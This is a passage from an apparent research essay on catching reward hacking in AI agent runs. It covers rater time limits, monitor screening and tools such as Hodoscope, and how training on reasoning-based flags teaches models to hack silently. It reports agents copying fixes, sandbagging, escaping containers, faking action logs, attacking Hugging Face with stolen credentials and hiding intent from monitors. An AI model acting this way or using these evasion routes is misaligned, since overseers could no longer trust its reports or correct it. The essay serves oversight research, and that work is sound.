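The experts in *EduPanel* also wrongly flagged 10% of correct ratings, and false alarms add up in a long run. Suppose a rater makes 24 separate judgments while reading a clean run, each with an independent 10% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.9^{24} \approx 92\%$$

To flag only 5% of clean runs, the rater would have to lower the false-alarm rate to about 0.2% per judgment. The rater would then leave many odd-looking passages unflagged, including some that are real evidence. So *r* can change for the same rater, and it probably falls as the amount of reading grows.

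Length also affects automated readers, which have no ten-minute limit. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), the existing methods found the critical step in 35% to 50% of short runs but in less than 15% of long ones. The models that Deshpande and colleagues tested on TRAIL also did worse on longer inputs. Length probably makes errors harder for people to find too, though perhaps for different reasons.

#### When the log is worth the time

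Suppose that raters who see only the final message catch a share *f* of bad runs. If other raters spend the same amount of time on the log alone, they do better when *P* is greater than *f*. Putting in the formula for *c* and solving for length gives

$$L < \frac{r v T}{1 - (1 - f)^{1/m}}$$

If *f* is 10%, reading the log for ten minutes is the better choice for runs of up to about 19,000 words with one incriminating passage, or 55,000 words with three. If *f* is 30%, these limits fall to about 6,300 and 17,000 words. Nobody seems to have measured *f* for reward hacking. It must vary a lot, since some agents describe their hack in the final message and others claim to have run tests they never ran.

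In practice, a rater with access to the log will read the message as well, because it's short. The log can then reduce detection only if it makes the rater worse at everything else. That could easily happen. Time spent on the log is time not spent running the code, and a reasonable-looking process can reassure people, as it did in Microsoft's second study. If the rater's chance of catching the problem without the log's help falls from *f* to *f*′, the log is worth showing when

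$$1 - (1 - f')(1 - cr)^m > f$$

For example, suppose that raters catch 30% of bad runs when they spend all their time on the message and the finished work, but only 15% from those two sources when they also have a log to read. If the log contains one incriminating passage, it has to be shorter than about 10,800 words for reading it to make up the difference. This calculation overstates the log's benefit because it assumes that the rater spends the full ten minutes on it.

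#### Reading that isn't random

The weakest assumption is that raters read at random. Let *k* be the rater's chance of reading the incriminating passage divided by their chance of reading an average passage of the same length. With one incriminating passage, the chance of detection becomes *kcr*, provided that *kc* is at most 1. In the 10,000-word example, a rater with a *k* of 3 catches 57% of the hacks, and one with a *k* of 0.5 catches just under 10%. Knowing where to look therefore affects detection more than any plausible change in reading speed.

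An engineer who knows the common hacks might go straight to changes in the test files. In HackBench, a rater could read the commands and skip their output. At ten seconds per command, the median run would take 44 minutes, and ten minutes would cover 60 of its 264 commands. If *r* stayed at 0.8, detection would rise from about 1% to 18%. The real rate would probably be lower, because many commands make sense only with their output, and some hacks are inside a script that a harmless-looking command runs.

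It's less clear what *k* is for ordinary raters. The experienced users whom Chen and colleagues surveyed about long reasoning traces differed in how they read them. Some began by asking whether the plan made sense, some went to the important assumptions or results, and one looked for mistakes where the model repeated itself. These are sensible ways to find unintentional errors. But a reward hack can follow a sound plan and produce an excellent result without any sign of struggle, and then all three habits would lead the rater away from it.

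The assumption that passages are independent can also fail. If an agent discusses a hack three times within the same hundred words, a rater will probably see all three mentions or none, so the result will be closer to the one-passage column.

### What raters missed under time limits

The best-known test of raters under time limits was done before trajectory review became common. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge models' answers from before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on human ratings. In one task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. The model had picked one and argued for it. In the other, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct,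 and could run it on their own tests.

Wen and colleagues report how often people accepted a wrong answer, and subtracting this from 100% gives the share they caught.

| Task | Time limit | Caught before training | Caught after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, reward model built for the task | 3 minutes | 59% | 35% |
| Passage questions, general reward model | 3 minutes | 53% | 30% |
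| Programs | 10 minutes | 70% | 52% |

The raters used the full three minutes on the passages both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540), so their effort hadn't dropped. But the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, and at 238 words a minute, raters could read less than a fifth of one in three minutes. The trained model gave them made-up or selective quotations for the text they didn't have time to read.

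The programming result is closer to reward hacking. In a pilot, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. The trained model wrote incorrect programs that could pass all the tests raters thought of. It also wrote code that was harder to read, which left raters more dependent on those tests.

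ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a later critique, questions the training half of this experiment. It reports that the reward model for the passage questions never received the passage, and that the model in training usually received too little of it to work out the answer. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and learned to be persuasive. In the only setting the critics reran, with these problems fixed and a newer model, training instead raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They also found that the original setup cut off roughly a third of the programming problems.

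So the experiment is poor evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. But the critics didn't repeat the human evaluation, and their objections don't apply to it. People given three minutes accepted most of the persuasive wrong answers, and they did only slightly better than chance on wrong answers from the untrained model.

Neither side tested the effect of the time limit. Every rater had one, so the results can't show how many more errors people would have caught with an hour. Groups of three to five people without a time limit produced the correct answers to the passage questions, which shows that the passages contained enough information to answer them, but a group's verdict isn't comparable to one person's.

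Newer tests don't fill this gap. In Microsoft's third study, everyone again had the same time limit. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), judges picked the more human-looking of two documents, and the fastest quarter of responses, which took under 10.6 seconds, had close to chance accuracy. But judges chose their own pace, and they may have spent longer on a pair because they had noticed something. Levy and colleagues found no benefit from extra time when people traced dependencies in reasoning, possibly because the answer wasn't visible in the text.

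The obvious experiment would be to give raters the same runs and randomly assign each rater a limit of five, fifteen or sixty minutes. It would cost little compared with most of the datasets in this section. If detection kept rising with more time, short limits would be causing raters to miss problems, but if it leveled off early, most of the extra time would be wasted.

### Rare targets and tired readers

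Psychologists have studied how people search for rare targets, mostly because airports and hospitals depend on such searches. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools in images that resembled X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. This increase in misses when targets are rare is called the low-prevalence effect.

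Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Karla Evans and colleagues reported in 2013 that radiologists missed about 12% of cancers in a test set where half of the mammograms showed cancer. When the researchers mixed the same cases into ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, the radiologists missed about 30%.

One reason is that people who rarely find anything give up sooner on each image. They also come to need stronger evidence before they say yes. In the model above, giving up sooner lowers *c* and needing stronger evidence lowers *r*, so rarity would worsen the table's figures even if the official time limit stayed the same.

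It is uncertain how far this carries over to agent runs. A screener looks at one image for seconds and knows what a knife looks like, while a rater reads for many minutes, may have to justify the verdict in writing, and is looking for something that could take dozens of forms. Raters also seem likely to stop early, because a log has many more places to stop, but the size of the effect could be quite different.

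Rating agent runs also differs from screening baggage because ordinary mistakes are common. Annotators found at least one error in 144 of the 148 TRAIL runs. A rater who keeps finding faults might stay more alert than a baggage screener who sees only clean bags. Or a rater who finds a formatting error might feel that the job is done and stop before reaching the hack. Radiologists have a similar problem, called satisfaction of search, in which finding one abnormality makes them more likely to miss a second.

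Reviewers' beliefs about the error rate may also affect how much they check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) models how much an AI's drafts should be checked and tests the model on reviewers who were apparently also AI models. When 30% of the drafts contained errors but reviewers were told that 3% did, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. When they were told the true rate, they always looked something up. The misplaced trust saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but, on the study's assumptions, lost 135 minutes later. Human raters who have heard that a model is well behaved could plausibly check too little for the same reason.

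Fatigue may also affect detection. In Norman Mackworth's wartime experiments, people watched a clock-like dial for occasional double jumps of the hand, a deliberately monotonous task, and missed more of them after the first half hour. The judges in *Can Humans Detect AI?* showed no such decline, and their choices were almost the same in the first, middle and last thirds of a session. But they were comparing pairs of documents, often within seconds, and had to make a choice for every pair. Reading hours of clean logs is probably more like watching Mackworth's dial, although no one has tested this.

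### When longer reasoning helps

OpenAI found that its monitors usually did better when models reasoned for longer, but a person needs more time to read the extra text. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), every form of assistance also made raters slower. Search results on their own slowed them the most, perhaps because raters read them carefully when they had no other help.

The coverage model makes it possible to say when longer reasoning should help. The expected number of incriminating passages that a rater recognizes is

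$$m c r = r v T \times \frac{m}{L}$$

For a given rater with a given amount of time, detection depends only on *m*/*L*, the number of incriminating passages per word. Longer reasoning therefore makes detection easier only if it has more incriminating passages per word, not just more in total.

Suppose that a 10,000-word run with one incriminating passage becomes a 20,000-word run with two. For a rater with ten minutes, the chance of catching the misconduct falls from 19% to 18%, though it would rise to 26% if the longer run had three passages. For a reader who always finishes the run, the chance rises from 80% to 96% with two passages. The same change in a model's reasoning could therefore help an automated monitor without helping the people who check the model's work.

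The equation leaves out one advantage of longer reasoning. A model that writes more may state outright an intention it would otherwise only have hinted at, which raises *r*. If the 20,000-word run still had only one passage, but one so explicit that no reader could miss it, the rater's chance would be 12%. This is still lower than the 19% for the shorter run because the rater has to come across the passage first.

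## Machine screening and summaries before human review

Reading every long run is impractical, so developers and evaluators usually have software read them first. A monitor or keyword search scores each run, people read the high-scoring ones, and their labels show how well the monitor works. Raters never open most of the runs, so even very careful raters won't catch a bad run that the software misses.

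### How a screening pipeline works

The UK AI Security Institute described an early version in detail. It had nine models attempt 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times each, which produced 6,390 runs, many of them longer than 10,000 words. The researchers wanted to know whether they could trust the pass rates, but the same steps could be used to look for misconduct.

The researchers started by reading a sample of failed runs from ten tasks. One model, labeled B4, kept refusing to work and often typed its refusal into the tool for submitting answers. They then collected statistics that don't require reading the runs, such as the number of messages in each. About 30% of B4's runs were around 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in those runs were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". A keyword search confirmed the pattern and also found a stock refusal in 10% of the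 runs by another model, B5. Someone who saw only the pass rates would have concluded that B4 was unable to do these tasks, when in fact it had refused to try them.

Finally, the researchers had GPT-4.1 search a subset of the runs for particular statements, such as that the task can't be solved with the information provided. Each query covered one message and one statement, because scanning whole runs had been less reliable. Scanning 90 failed runs cost about £30 per statement. At that price, scanning all 6,390 runs would cost about £2,100 per statement, while a person who took 20 minutes per run would need about 2,100 hours. The researchers only spot-checked the results and didn't scan the models' hidden reasoning.

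Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) describe a general procedure for this kind of work in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*. An analyst decides what the analysis is for, organizes the logs, explores them, picks specific signals, builds a scanner (any automated way to detect a pattern), validates it, and uses the results. In their worked example, they first searched for refusals using the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals but missed those that were worded differently, so they gave a language model definitions of four categories, from no refusal to a persistent one. On 400 runs that a researcher had labeled, the model chose the right category 99% of the time. The comparison also led them to widen one definition to cover agents that gave up and claimed the task was impossible.

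That accuracy in detecting refusals probably won't carry over to reward hacking, because an agent that refuses usually says so. Dubois and colleagues note that scanners detect explicit signs of reward hacking better than subtle ones.

Their advice on validation matters more for raters. If raters label only the flagged runs, they learn how many flags are false but not how many bad runs the scanner missed. They also need to label some unflagged runs, ideally without knowing what the scanner concluded. A company could do both by mixing unflagged runs into the review queue without showing which runs were flagged.

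### What screening saves

Suppose that 1% of 10,000 runs are bad. METR's best monitor caught 87% of the reward hacks in MALT at a false alarm rate of 5%. At those rates, it would flag 87 of the 100 bad runs and 495 of the 9,900 good ones, or 582 in total. At 20 minutes each, people could read the flagged runs in 194 hours, compared with about 3,333 hours for all 10,000, but they would not see the 13 bad runs that the monitor missed.

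Most flags would be false even though the monitor is fairly accurate. If *p* is the share of runs that are bad, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

$$\text{share of flagged runs that are bad} = \frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)f}$$

This is 15% in the example. It depends heavily on how common bad runs are, which nobody knows in advance.

| Bad runs in 10,000 | Runs flagged | Bad runs among them | Hours of review | Bad runs never read |
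|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (0.1%) | 508 | 9 | 169 | 1 |
| 100 (1%) | 582 | 87 | 194 | 13 |
| 1,000 (10%) | 1,320 | 870 | 440 | 130 |

Even with so many false alarms, screening is much better than random sampling. If people used the same 194 hours to review 582 runs picked at random, only about six runs would be bad. Screening may also make people more alert, because bad runs are 15 times as common among flagged runs.

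But raters still have to recognize the bad runs they are shown. Participants in Microsoft's third display study caught 13 of 24 wrong outputs. If raters did as well here, they would catch about 47 of the 87 bad runs that reached them, so they would miss more bad runs than the monitor did. Raising the monitor's catch rate from 87% to 95% would help raters catch only about four more. In this example, it would be better to spend money on helping raters recognize hacks.

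The 87% figure is uncertain. It comes from 103 hacks, so chance could move it by six or seven percentage points either way. METR also found many of those hacks by methods that are more likely to catch obvious cases.

A developer that monitors its own use of agents can't tolerate a false alarm rate anywhere near 5%. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI has monitored tens of millions of its internal coding runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to human reviewers, and many of these alerts came from deliberate tests by staff. That is at most about one alert per 10,000 runs. A 5% false alarm rate on just ten million runs would produce 500,000 false alarms, or about 167,000 hours of review. OpenAI must therefore use a much stricter cutoff than METR, which normally means more misses.

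OpenAI also says that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees reported separately. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often the monitor misses behavior that employees also miss.

### Why misses are hard to find

METR's monitor overlooked the slowed clock in a way that is especially bad for a screening pipeline. The run scored 0 out of 10, so no reasonable change to the cutoff would have sent it to a person. The written verdict credited the agent with "valid algorithmic optimizations", so even a reviewer who had received it would have had a reason not to look further.

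Most of the monitors that METR tested rarely used the middle of the scale, although GPT-5 used it more than others. When scores bunch at the two ends, lowering the cutoff sends few extra runs to human review, and it can't catch a missed run that has the lowest possible score. METR used other methods to find a few obvious hacks that its monitors had missed.

One remedy is to add a second monitor. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, the two together would miss about 2 of the 100 bad runs instead of 13. They would also flag 470 more good runs, which would nearly double the review time. Independent mistakes are unlikely, however, because the same reassuring comments in the code could mislead both monitors. A keyword search or a check for implausible scores would differ more from the first monitor. Dubois and colleagues recommend reading the cases where different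 methods disagree.

Checking unflagged runs by hand takes a great deal of reading. In the example, 13 of the 9,418 unflagged runs are bad. A reviewer who read 200 unflagged runs at random, which would take 67 hours, would have about a 76% chance of finding none of the bad ones. That result would still be compatible with as many as 140 missed bad runs, at the usual 95% confidence level. To have a 95% chance of finding even one of the 13, people would have to read about 1,940 unflagged runs, which would take about 650 hours, more than three times as long as reviewing the flagged ones.

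Reviewers could save time by concentrating on unflagged runs that look odd for some other reason. Dubois and colleagues suggest checking successes with suspiciously few steps, for example, because the agent may have found a shortcut. A sample chosen this way is more likely to include a problem that the screening missed, but it makes the total number of misses harder to estimate.

### Looking for unusual actions

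All of these methods require someone to say roughly what counts as bad. A model can miss a kind of cheating that its instructions don't describe. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) showed Claude Opus 4.6 an action in which an agent used `git log`, which lists a project's past changes, to find the official fix for the bug it was supposed to fix. The model called this "a routine investigation step". It identified the problem only after they gave it a report describing the exploit.

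Hodoscope is a tool that shows people which of an agent's actions are unusual and leaves them to judge those actions. It splits every run into single actions. A language model then summarizes each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for the likely purpose, leaving out file names and other project details. Another model turns the summaries into lists of numbers, so that similar actions get similar numbers, and the tool plots them on a two-dimensional map. Searching for a function appears in about the same place on the map whichever project the agent was working on.

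The tool then compares groups of runs, such as those of different models on the same tasks. For group *g* and a point *p* on the map, it calculates

$$\Delta_g(p) = \hat{f}_g(p) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g' \neq g} \hat{f}_{g'}(p)$$

Here *f̂* measures how densely a group's actions cluster around the point, and *K* is the number of groups. The result is positive where group *g*'s actions are denser than the average for the other groups, and the map colors those regions red. A reviewer clicks on a few points in a red region, reads the original actions and decides whether anything is wrong.

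This method exposed a flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which most of a project's code is removed and the agent must rewrite it. One model, MiniMax-M2.5, had a distinctive cluster of actions involving the project's history, which still contained the original code, and the agent had been copying it. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost more than 12 points each. The scores are consistent with a test of only 16 tasks, so the largest drop was probably from eight solved tasks to three. However, the model's average time per task also rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds, which is consistent with it having copied code before.

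Zhong and colleagues also measured how many actions a reviewer would have to read in the tool's suggested order, or in random order, to reach the first confirmed case.

| Test | Actions read with Hodoscope | Actions read in random order |
|---|---|---|
| Commit0, copied code | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench, tasks that can't be passed honestly | 4 | 91 |
| SWE-bench, copied bug fixes | 3 | 29 |

The researchers estimate from these results that the tool cuts review effort by a factor of 6 to 23. The lower figure means reading one action instead of six, which hardly matters in practice. The ImpossibleBench result is more impressive, since only 1.1% of its actions were misconduct. But the measure stops at the first case, so it shows how quickly reviewers could discover a type of cheating but not how many bad runs they would find. The researchers did the case-study reviews themselves, and less expert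 reviewers might not see why a cluster of history commands matters.

Hodoscope also needs a useful comparison, because no group stands out if every model cheats in the same way. A hack that occurs in only one run won't form a cluster, and many red regions will just reflect a model's preferred way of debugging. The tool therefore suits an evaluator who has thousands of runs and wants to know what kinds of behavior to look for, but it can't establish whether a particular run is clean.

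Once people have found a new kind of hack, they can describe it to a monitor. Zhong and colleagues added six examples from ImpossibleBench to a monitor's instructions, which already said to look for cheating. At a 5% false alarm rate, GPT-4.1's detection rate rose from 36% to 44%, but GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 86% to 58%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the examples may have made the stronger model focus too narrowly on those hacks. A team that adds examples to a monitor's instructions would have to test the monitor again to find out whether its detection had become worse.

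### Summaries and excerpts

Reviewers often get a summary of a flagged run, or the passage that triggered the flag, instead of the full log. This saves time. Dubois and colleagues ask scanners for citations partly because scanners sometimes report content that isn't in the log, and a reviewer with a line number can quickly reject such a false alarm.

An excerpt is less useful for understanding a real problem. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at about five turns before and after a moment of interest, which would be plenty for a replaced clock. It may not be enough when an agent evades instructions, because the rule it broke could be hundreds of messages earlier. For the coin-flip hacks in BAITBENCH, where the problem was the number of attempts, the relevant steps covered about half the run. A reviewer with only an excerpt sees just a fragment of the run, as does a reviewer with only the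 final message.

Summaries can also repeat the agent's own account of what it did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a run in which an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private project and labeled it as routine diagnostics. The AI model that summarized the run for the investigators didn't make clear that the act was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second model check the summary, its response was that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change. METR found that the model often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about. The second check therefore gave no protection, and the investigators caught the error only by looking more closely at the run.

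### Faults spread across many runs

Some misconduct, such as sandbagging, is hard to see in any single run, however well a person reads it. An agent that fails an easy task may just be unlucky, but failing easy tasks while solving harder ones of the same kind is suspicious.

The incident METR investigated is a much larger example. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must attack a program through one specified flaw. OpenAI meant them to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found that they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the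 agents' message board, and about 1,300 runs with the reasoning included.

A rater who read one complete run would often have seen that something was badly wrong, since agents wrote openly that the attack was outside their task. The investigators could see how agents had organized the attack only by tracing messages from the agents that wrote them to the agents that read them. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and the attack grew out of a joint effort to learn how the test was scored. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. In 30 runs that METR sampled at random, nine agents had at some point received work that traced back to that agent.

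Tracing also suggested another explanation for runs that looked like ordinary failures. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts but would give the other agents information. In one five-minute period, seven agents stopped running, and another agent then warned the group to end an experiment whose volunteers had gone silent. Viewed alone, each of those seven runs could pass for a crash. METR didn't have time to confirm that the experiment caused the agents to stop.

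The investigators even had to question the action log, which an agent normally can't alter. At least 96 runs, about 7%, contained faked entries. The agents had broken out of their containers and interfered with the software that ran their commands, so a log could show one command when the computer had run another. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" printed "SPOOFTEST". Every fake METR found was a small, obvious experiment, and the preparations for it were visible earlier in the log. A rater who saw only a later excerpt would have had no reason to doubt it.

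The investigators couldn't read all the runs themselves. Most were many millions of tokens long, and even at one million each, a person reading 238 words a minute would have needed about 34 working years. The investigators relied instead on agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol. They estimate that the analysis used about $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI provided free.

The investigators made twelve sweeps through the complete set of runs, each for one kind of behavior, such as tampering with records or trying to alert humans. In each sweep, the model listed relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent read the top-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, then wrote a report. The investigators themselves read many of the board's messages and selected parts of the runs, mostly those the analysis agents had picked out. The agents produced well over a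 thousand pages of analysis, and for several sweeps the investigators didn't have time to read much of it.

This worked best when the investigators already knew what they wanted to find. An early sweep for deception missed the faked log entries. The investigators discovered the faking in follow-up work and designed a new sweep for it, but that sweep still missed the faking by the agent that had founded the message board. METR thinks a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors, but that the investigation would have been completely infeasible without the agents. METR also couldn't rule out that the analysis agents were deliberately deceptive, since about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model.

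Choosing which runs to review caused as much trouble as reading them. OpenAI first supplied about 285 runs, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, but they contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. A later set, chosen by a simple search for the message board's address, was nearly complete. METR could check this because the board was a separate record. The new set contained the likely source of 99 of the 100 messages that METR picked from the board at random.

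## What happens to a rater's finding

Suppose a rater marks a run as reward hacking because the agent copied its bug fix from a later version of the project and admitted this in its reasoning. The label may go into training, where it changes the model's score for that run, or it may go to someone studying how the model cheated. The rater probably can't tell which, but it matters because training on a label can remove the kind of evidence the rater used.

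### When the label becomes a training signal

If a rater's flag lowers the score of runs with a suspicious plan in the reasoning, a model in training can raise its score again by not cheating, or by cheating without writing about it. Leaving the plan out of the reasoning is often the smaller change. For example, an agent that copies the fix for a bug only has to omit a sentence, whereas to stop cheating it would have to fix the bug itself, which it may not be able to do.

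OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalizing a model for "bad thoughts", such as a plan to get around a test, didn't stop most of the misbehavior, and the model learned to hide its intent. In the same work, GPT-4o, used as a monitor, caught far more hacks when it could read the model's reasoning, so the penalty removed the monitor's best evidence.

Unlike OpenAI, which applied its penalty on purpose, Google penalized its model's written reasoning by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that this happened in a small training run that wasn't part of any released model, when a penalty meant for shortcuts also reached the reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's safety report. During training, hacking-related terms in the reasoning fell by 61%,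 but solution features associated with reward hacking rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80. So the 61% drop probably came mostly from the model writing less about each hack. Someone who counted suspicious words would have thought the model was improving when it was getting worse.

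Google also had a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible, presumably to the grader. In that run, the amount of talk about hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop, though it comes from comparing two small runs.

### Penalizing only the action

A developer might try to avoid the problem by penalizing the copied fix and ignoring what the model wrote about it. This doesn't fully work if raters use the reasoning to find the hack. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyzes agents that earn rewards for completing a task and lose some when an imperfect monitor catches a violation. Training can favor the violation whenever it pays better on average, even after penalties. In a simple version, a hack earns *G* more than an honest attempt, a reader catches it with probability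 *d*, and the penalty is *C*. Hacking pays if

$$G > dC$$

Let *G* be 1, and take *d* from OpenAI's two coding hacks, where the monitor caught 95% when it could see the reasoning and 60% when it couldn't. Assume that a hack the model doesn't mention in its reasoning is as hard to catch as one whose reasoning the monitor can't see. With a penalty of 1.4, a model that hacks openly loses 0.33 on average compared with honest work, while a model that hacks silently gains 0.16. Any penalty between about 1.05 and 1.67 likewise makes only silent hacking profitable. A larger penalty would make both kinds unprofitable, but it would also penalize honest runs more heavily when a reader flagged them by mistake.

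When a model leaves evidence of a hack out of its reasoning, its gain is the resulting drop in the detection rate multiplied by the penalty. So the more the reasoning helps raters catch hacks, the more a model gains by leaving the evidence out, even if the rating form covers only actions.

One remedy would be to use two groups of raters. The first would see only the actions and results, and their labels would go into training. The second would read the reasoning, and their findings would never affect a score. A model would then gain nothing by hiding its plans from the second group. The drawback is that the first group would miss more hacks when labeling, because they would have less evidence.

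Even leaving the reasoning ungraded wouldn't guarantee that it's honest. Baum argues that training can still favor motivated reasoning. For example, an agent with orders to stay inside a test network might convince itself that an outside server is part of the exercise. If it then breaks in, completes the task and isn't caught, training reinforces both the argument and the break-in. A rater who later reads the trace would find a mistaken belief but no sign of intent to break a rule. Baum's case is theoretical, but it is a reason not to treat a clean trace as proof of good motives, even when the developer didn't grade the reasoning.

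Training can also penalize a model for behaving well. *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi's blog review of Google's report, quotes a trace in which the model considers hijacking a compiler. It reasons that doing so would make it a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper, and that it must not do it. A rater could reasonably flag this as scheming-like, since the model is thinking about how it will look. But if the flag lowered the run's score, training would punish the model for reasoning its way out of a hack. The next version might not mention the temptation, and a reader couldn't tell from the trace whether it had resisted or given in.

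### Labels that only inform people

A finding can be useful without affecting any run's score. If raters report that an agent copied a fix from the project's history, the developer can delete the history, as the maintainers of Commit0 did. This stops both open and silent copying. Labels can also show how many bad runs a monitor misses, which is how METR used the labels in MALT.

Google describes a similar policy in a passage that thezvi quotes. Google says it uses signals from its monitors to help harden training environments, but avoids training directly against the monitors or using their output as a training signal. Its stated reason is to keep the reasoning useful for monitoring, and it urges other developers to do the same. OpenAI's 2025 recommendation was narrower, advising against "strong optimization pressure" on the reasoning of frontier models, which leaves room for weak pressure.

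Google's passage mentions automated monitors but not human raters. A rater's label would create the same pressure if it were based on the reasoning and used in the reward, so a developer could follow the passage's wording and still lose the evidence. The accidental run also shows that a policy isn't enough unless someone checks what the graders can see.

Some human work on reasoning is used in training. Contractors have written out their thoughts in a chatbot's voice for models to imitate, and others have corrected the steps of mathematical derivations. This is less dangerous than penalizing confessions, because it teaches a model how to solve a problem and doesn't single out confessions for removal. But a model could learn to leave out doubtful thoughts if the examples never include them.

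Investigation isn't completely separate from training either. Suppose a developer trains eight versions of a model, has raters read samples from each, and releases the version with the fewest flags. That version may hack the least, or it may only mention hacking the least. Choosing a version this way favors fewer flags, as reinforcement learning would, but much more weakly. The developer could check whether the released version really hacks less by comparing all eight on hacks that software can detect without the reasoning.

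OpenAI also suggested having a separate model summarize or clean up the raw reasoning before ordinary users see it, because the original might break OpenAI's content rules. That way, nobody has to train the original to look acceptable. If raters get the cleaned-up version, their ratings put less pressure on the original trace, but they may not see the sentence that would have revealed the hack.

### What the form has room for

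The other path for a finding is a report to someone who can investigate, and that report starts with the rating form. If the form asks which of two solutions is better, it also needs a place for a rater to note that both agents read the answer file.

The clearest public example of a route for raters to report concerns comes from chat rating. According to Cox, the guide for OpenAI's Project Lily tells reviewers to escalate tasks "with potential safety concerns" or personal information. Reviewers also write free-text critiques of the replies. But the guide was written for conversations, and it's unclear whether a reviewer would treat a model's false claim to have checked something as a safety concern.

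In older guidelines, safety mostly means harmful content. Futurism describes leaked "safety guidelines" from Surge AI, last updated in July 2024, which cover topics including medical advice, sexually explicit content, hate speech and violence. A rater trained on topics like these might not see a safety problem when a coding agent replaces the clock used to time its own program, because the agent's output contains nothing offensive.

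No form for reviewing trajectories seems to be public. According to Turing's advertisement, raters justify their rankings in writing, where they could mention a suspicious command. But it is unclear whether anyone reads these justifications. If the developer only needs the ranking, a remark about reward hacking could go unread in a database among thousands of remarks about code style.

In a survey by the Communications Workers of America, some raters said they were frustrated at having no way to give nuanced feedback that could improve the tools they rated. Many escalated or skipped tasks when they ran short of time, so an escalation doesn't always mean that a rater found a problem with the content. A vendor that treats escalations mainly as unfinished work could easily overlook a warning among them.

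Google narrowed one such route in late 2024. Its raters had been passing specialized answers to someone who knew the subject, but a new policy encouraged them to rate the parts they understood. That approach would be risky for agent runs, because a rater who understands the final message but not the commands could give the message a good rating without reading the commands.

### What raters know about the client and the other runs

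A concern can reach a safety team only if somebody along the way knows which team to tell. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* reports that Mercor has not told contractors whose AI they are training. Other workers do know the client. Search raters at Telus work on Google products, and staff at the outsourcing firm Sama used Meta's own software.

Even then, the work often passes through several companies. The union's 160 respondents worked for 28 vendors. One of these, GlobalLogic, employs some raters directly and others through at least seven staffing firms. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) cites an estimate that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries for data work. A rater at the end of such a chain may have to convince a team lead at one company, who tells a project manager at another,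 who tells the client. If, hypothetically, each of three people passed on 70% of the serious concerns they received, about a third would get through.

Raters may not know the purpose of their work, just as they may not know the client. One worker in the union's report had labeled satellite images without knowing what they were for. Misconduct in an agent run is harder to judge without knowing the run's purpose. An agent that attacks a server may be doing what a security test requires, or it may have escaped from the test. METR's investigators could tell which because they knew how OpenAI had set up the exercise.

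Most rating work is also split into separate tasks. Bianet describes tasks as self-contained units, and reviewers on Project Lily pick one task at a time from a dashboard. They get an overview of the user's past chats but can learn little from it about the model's habits. There's no public evidence that trajectory raters can look up the same model's other runs, which they would often need in order to recognize sandbagging.

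Raters could partly make up for this by comparing notes. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) describes Slack channels where contractors already do this to catch one kind of cheating, posting examples and asking whether a colleague's work looks AI-generated. They could do the same with odd agent behavior, provided someone with authority was paying attention. On the project Bianet describes, team leads rarely answered questions about broken tasks or changed guidelines, and some set their status to "No DMs!"

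### The risk of being wrong, or of being right alone

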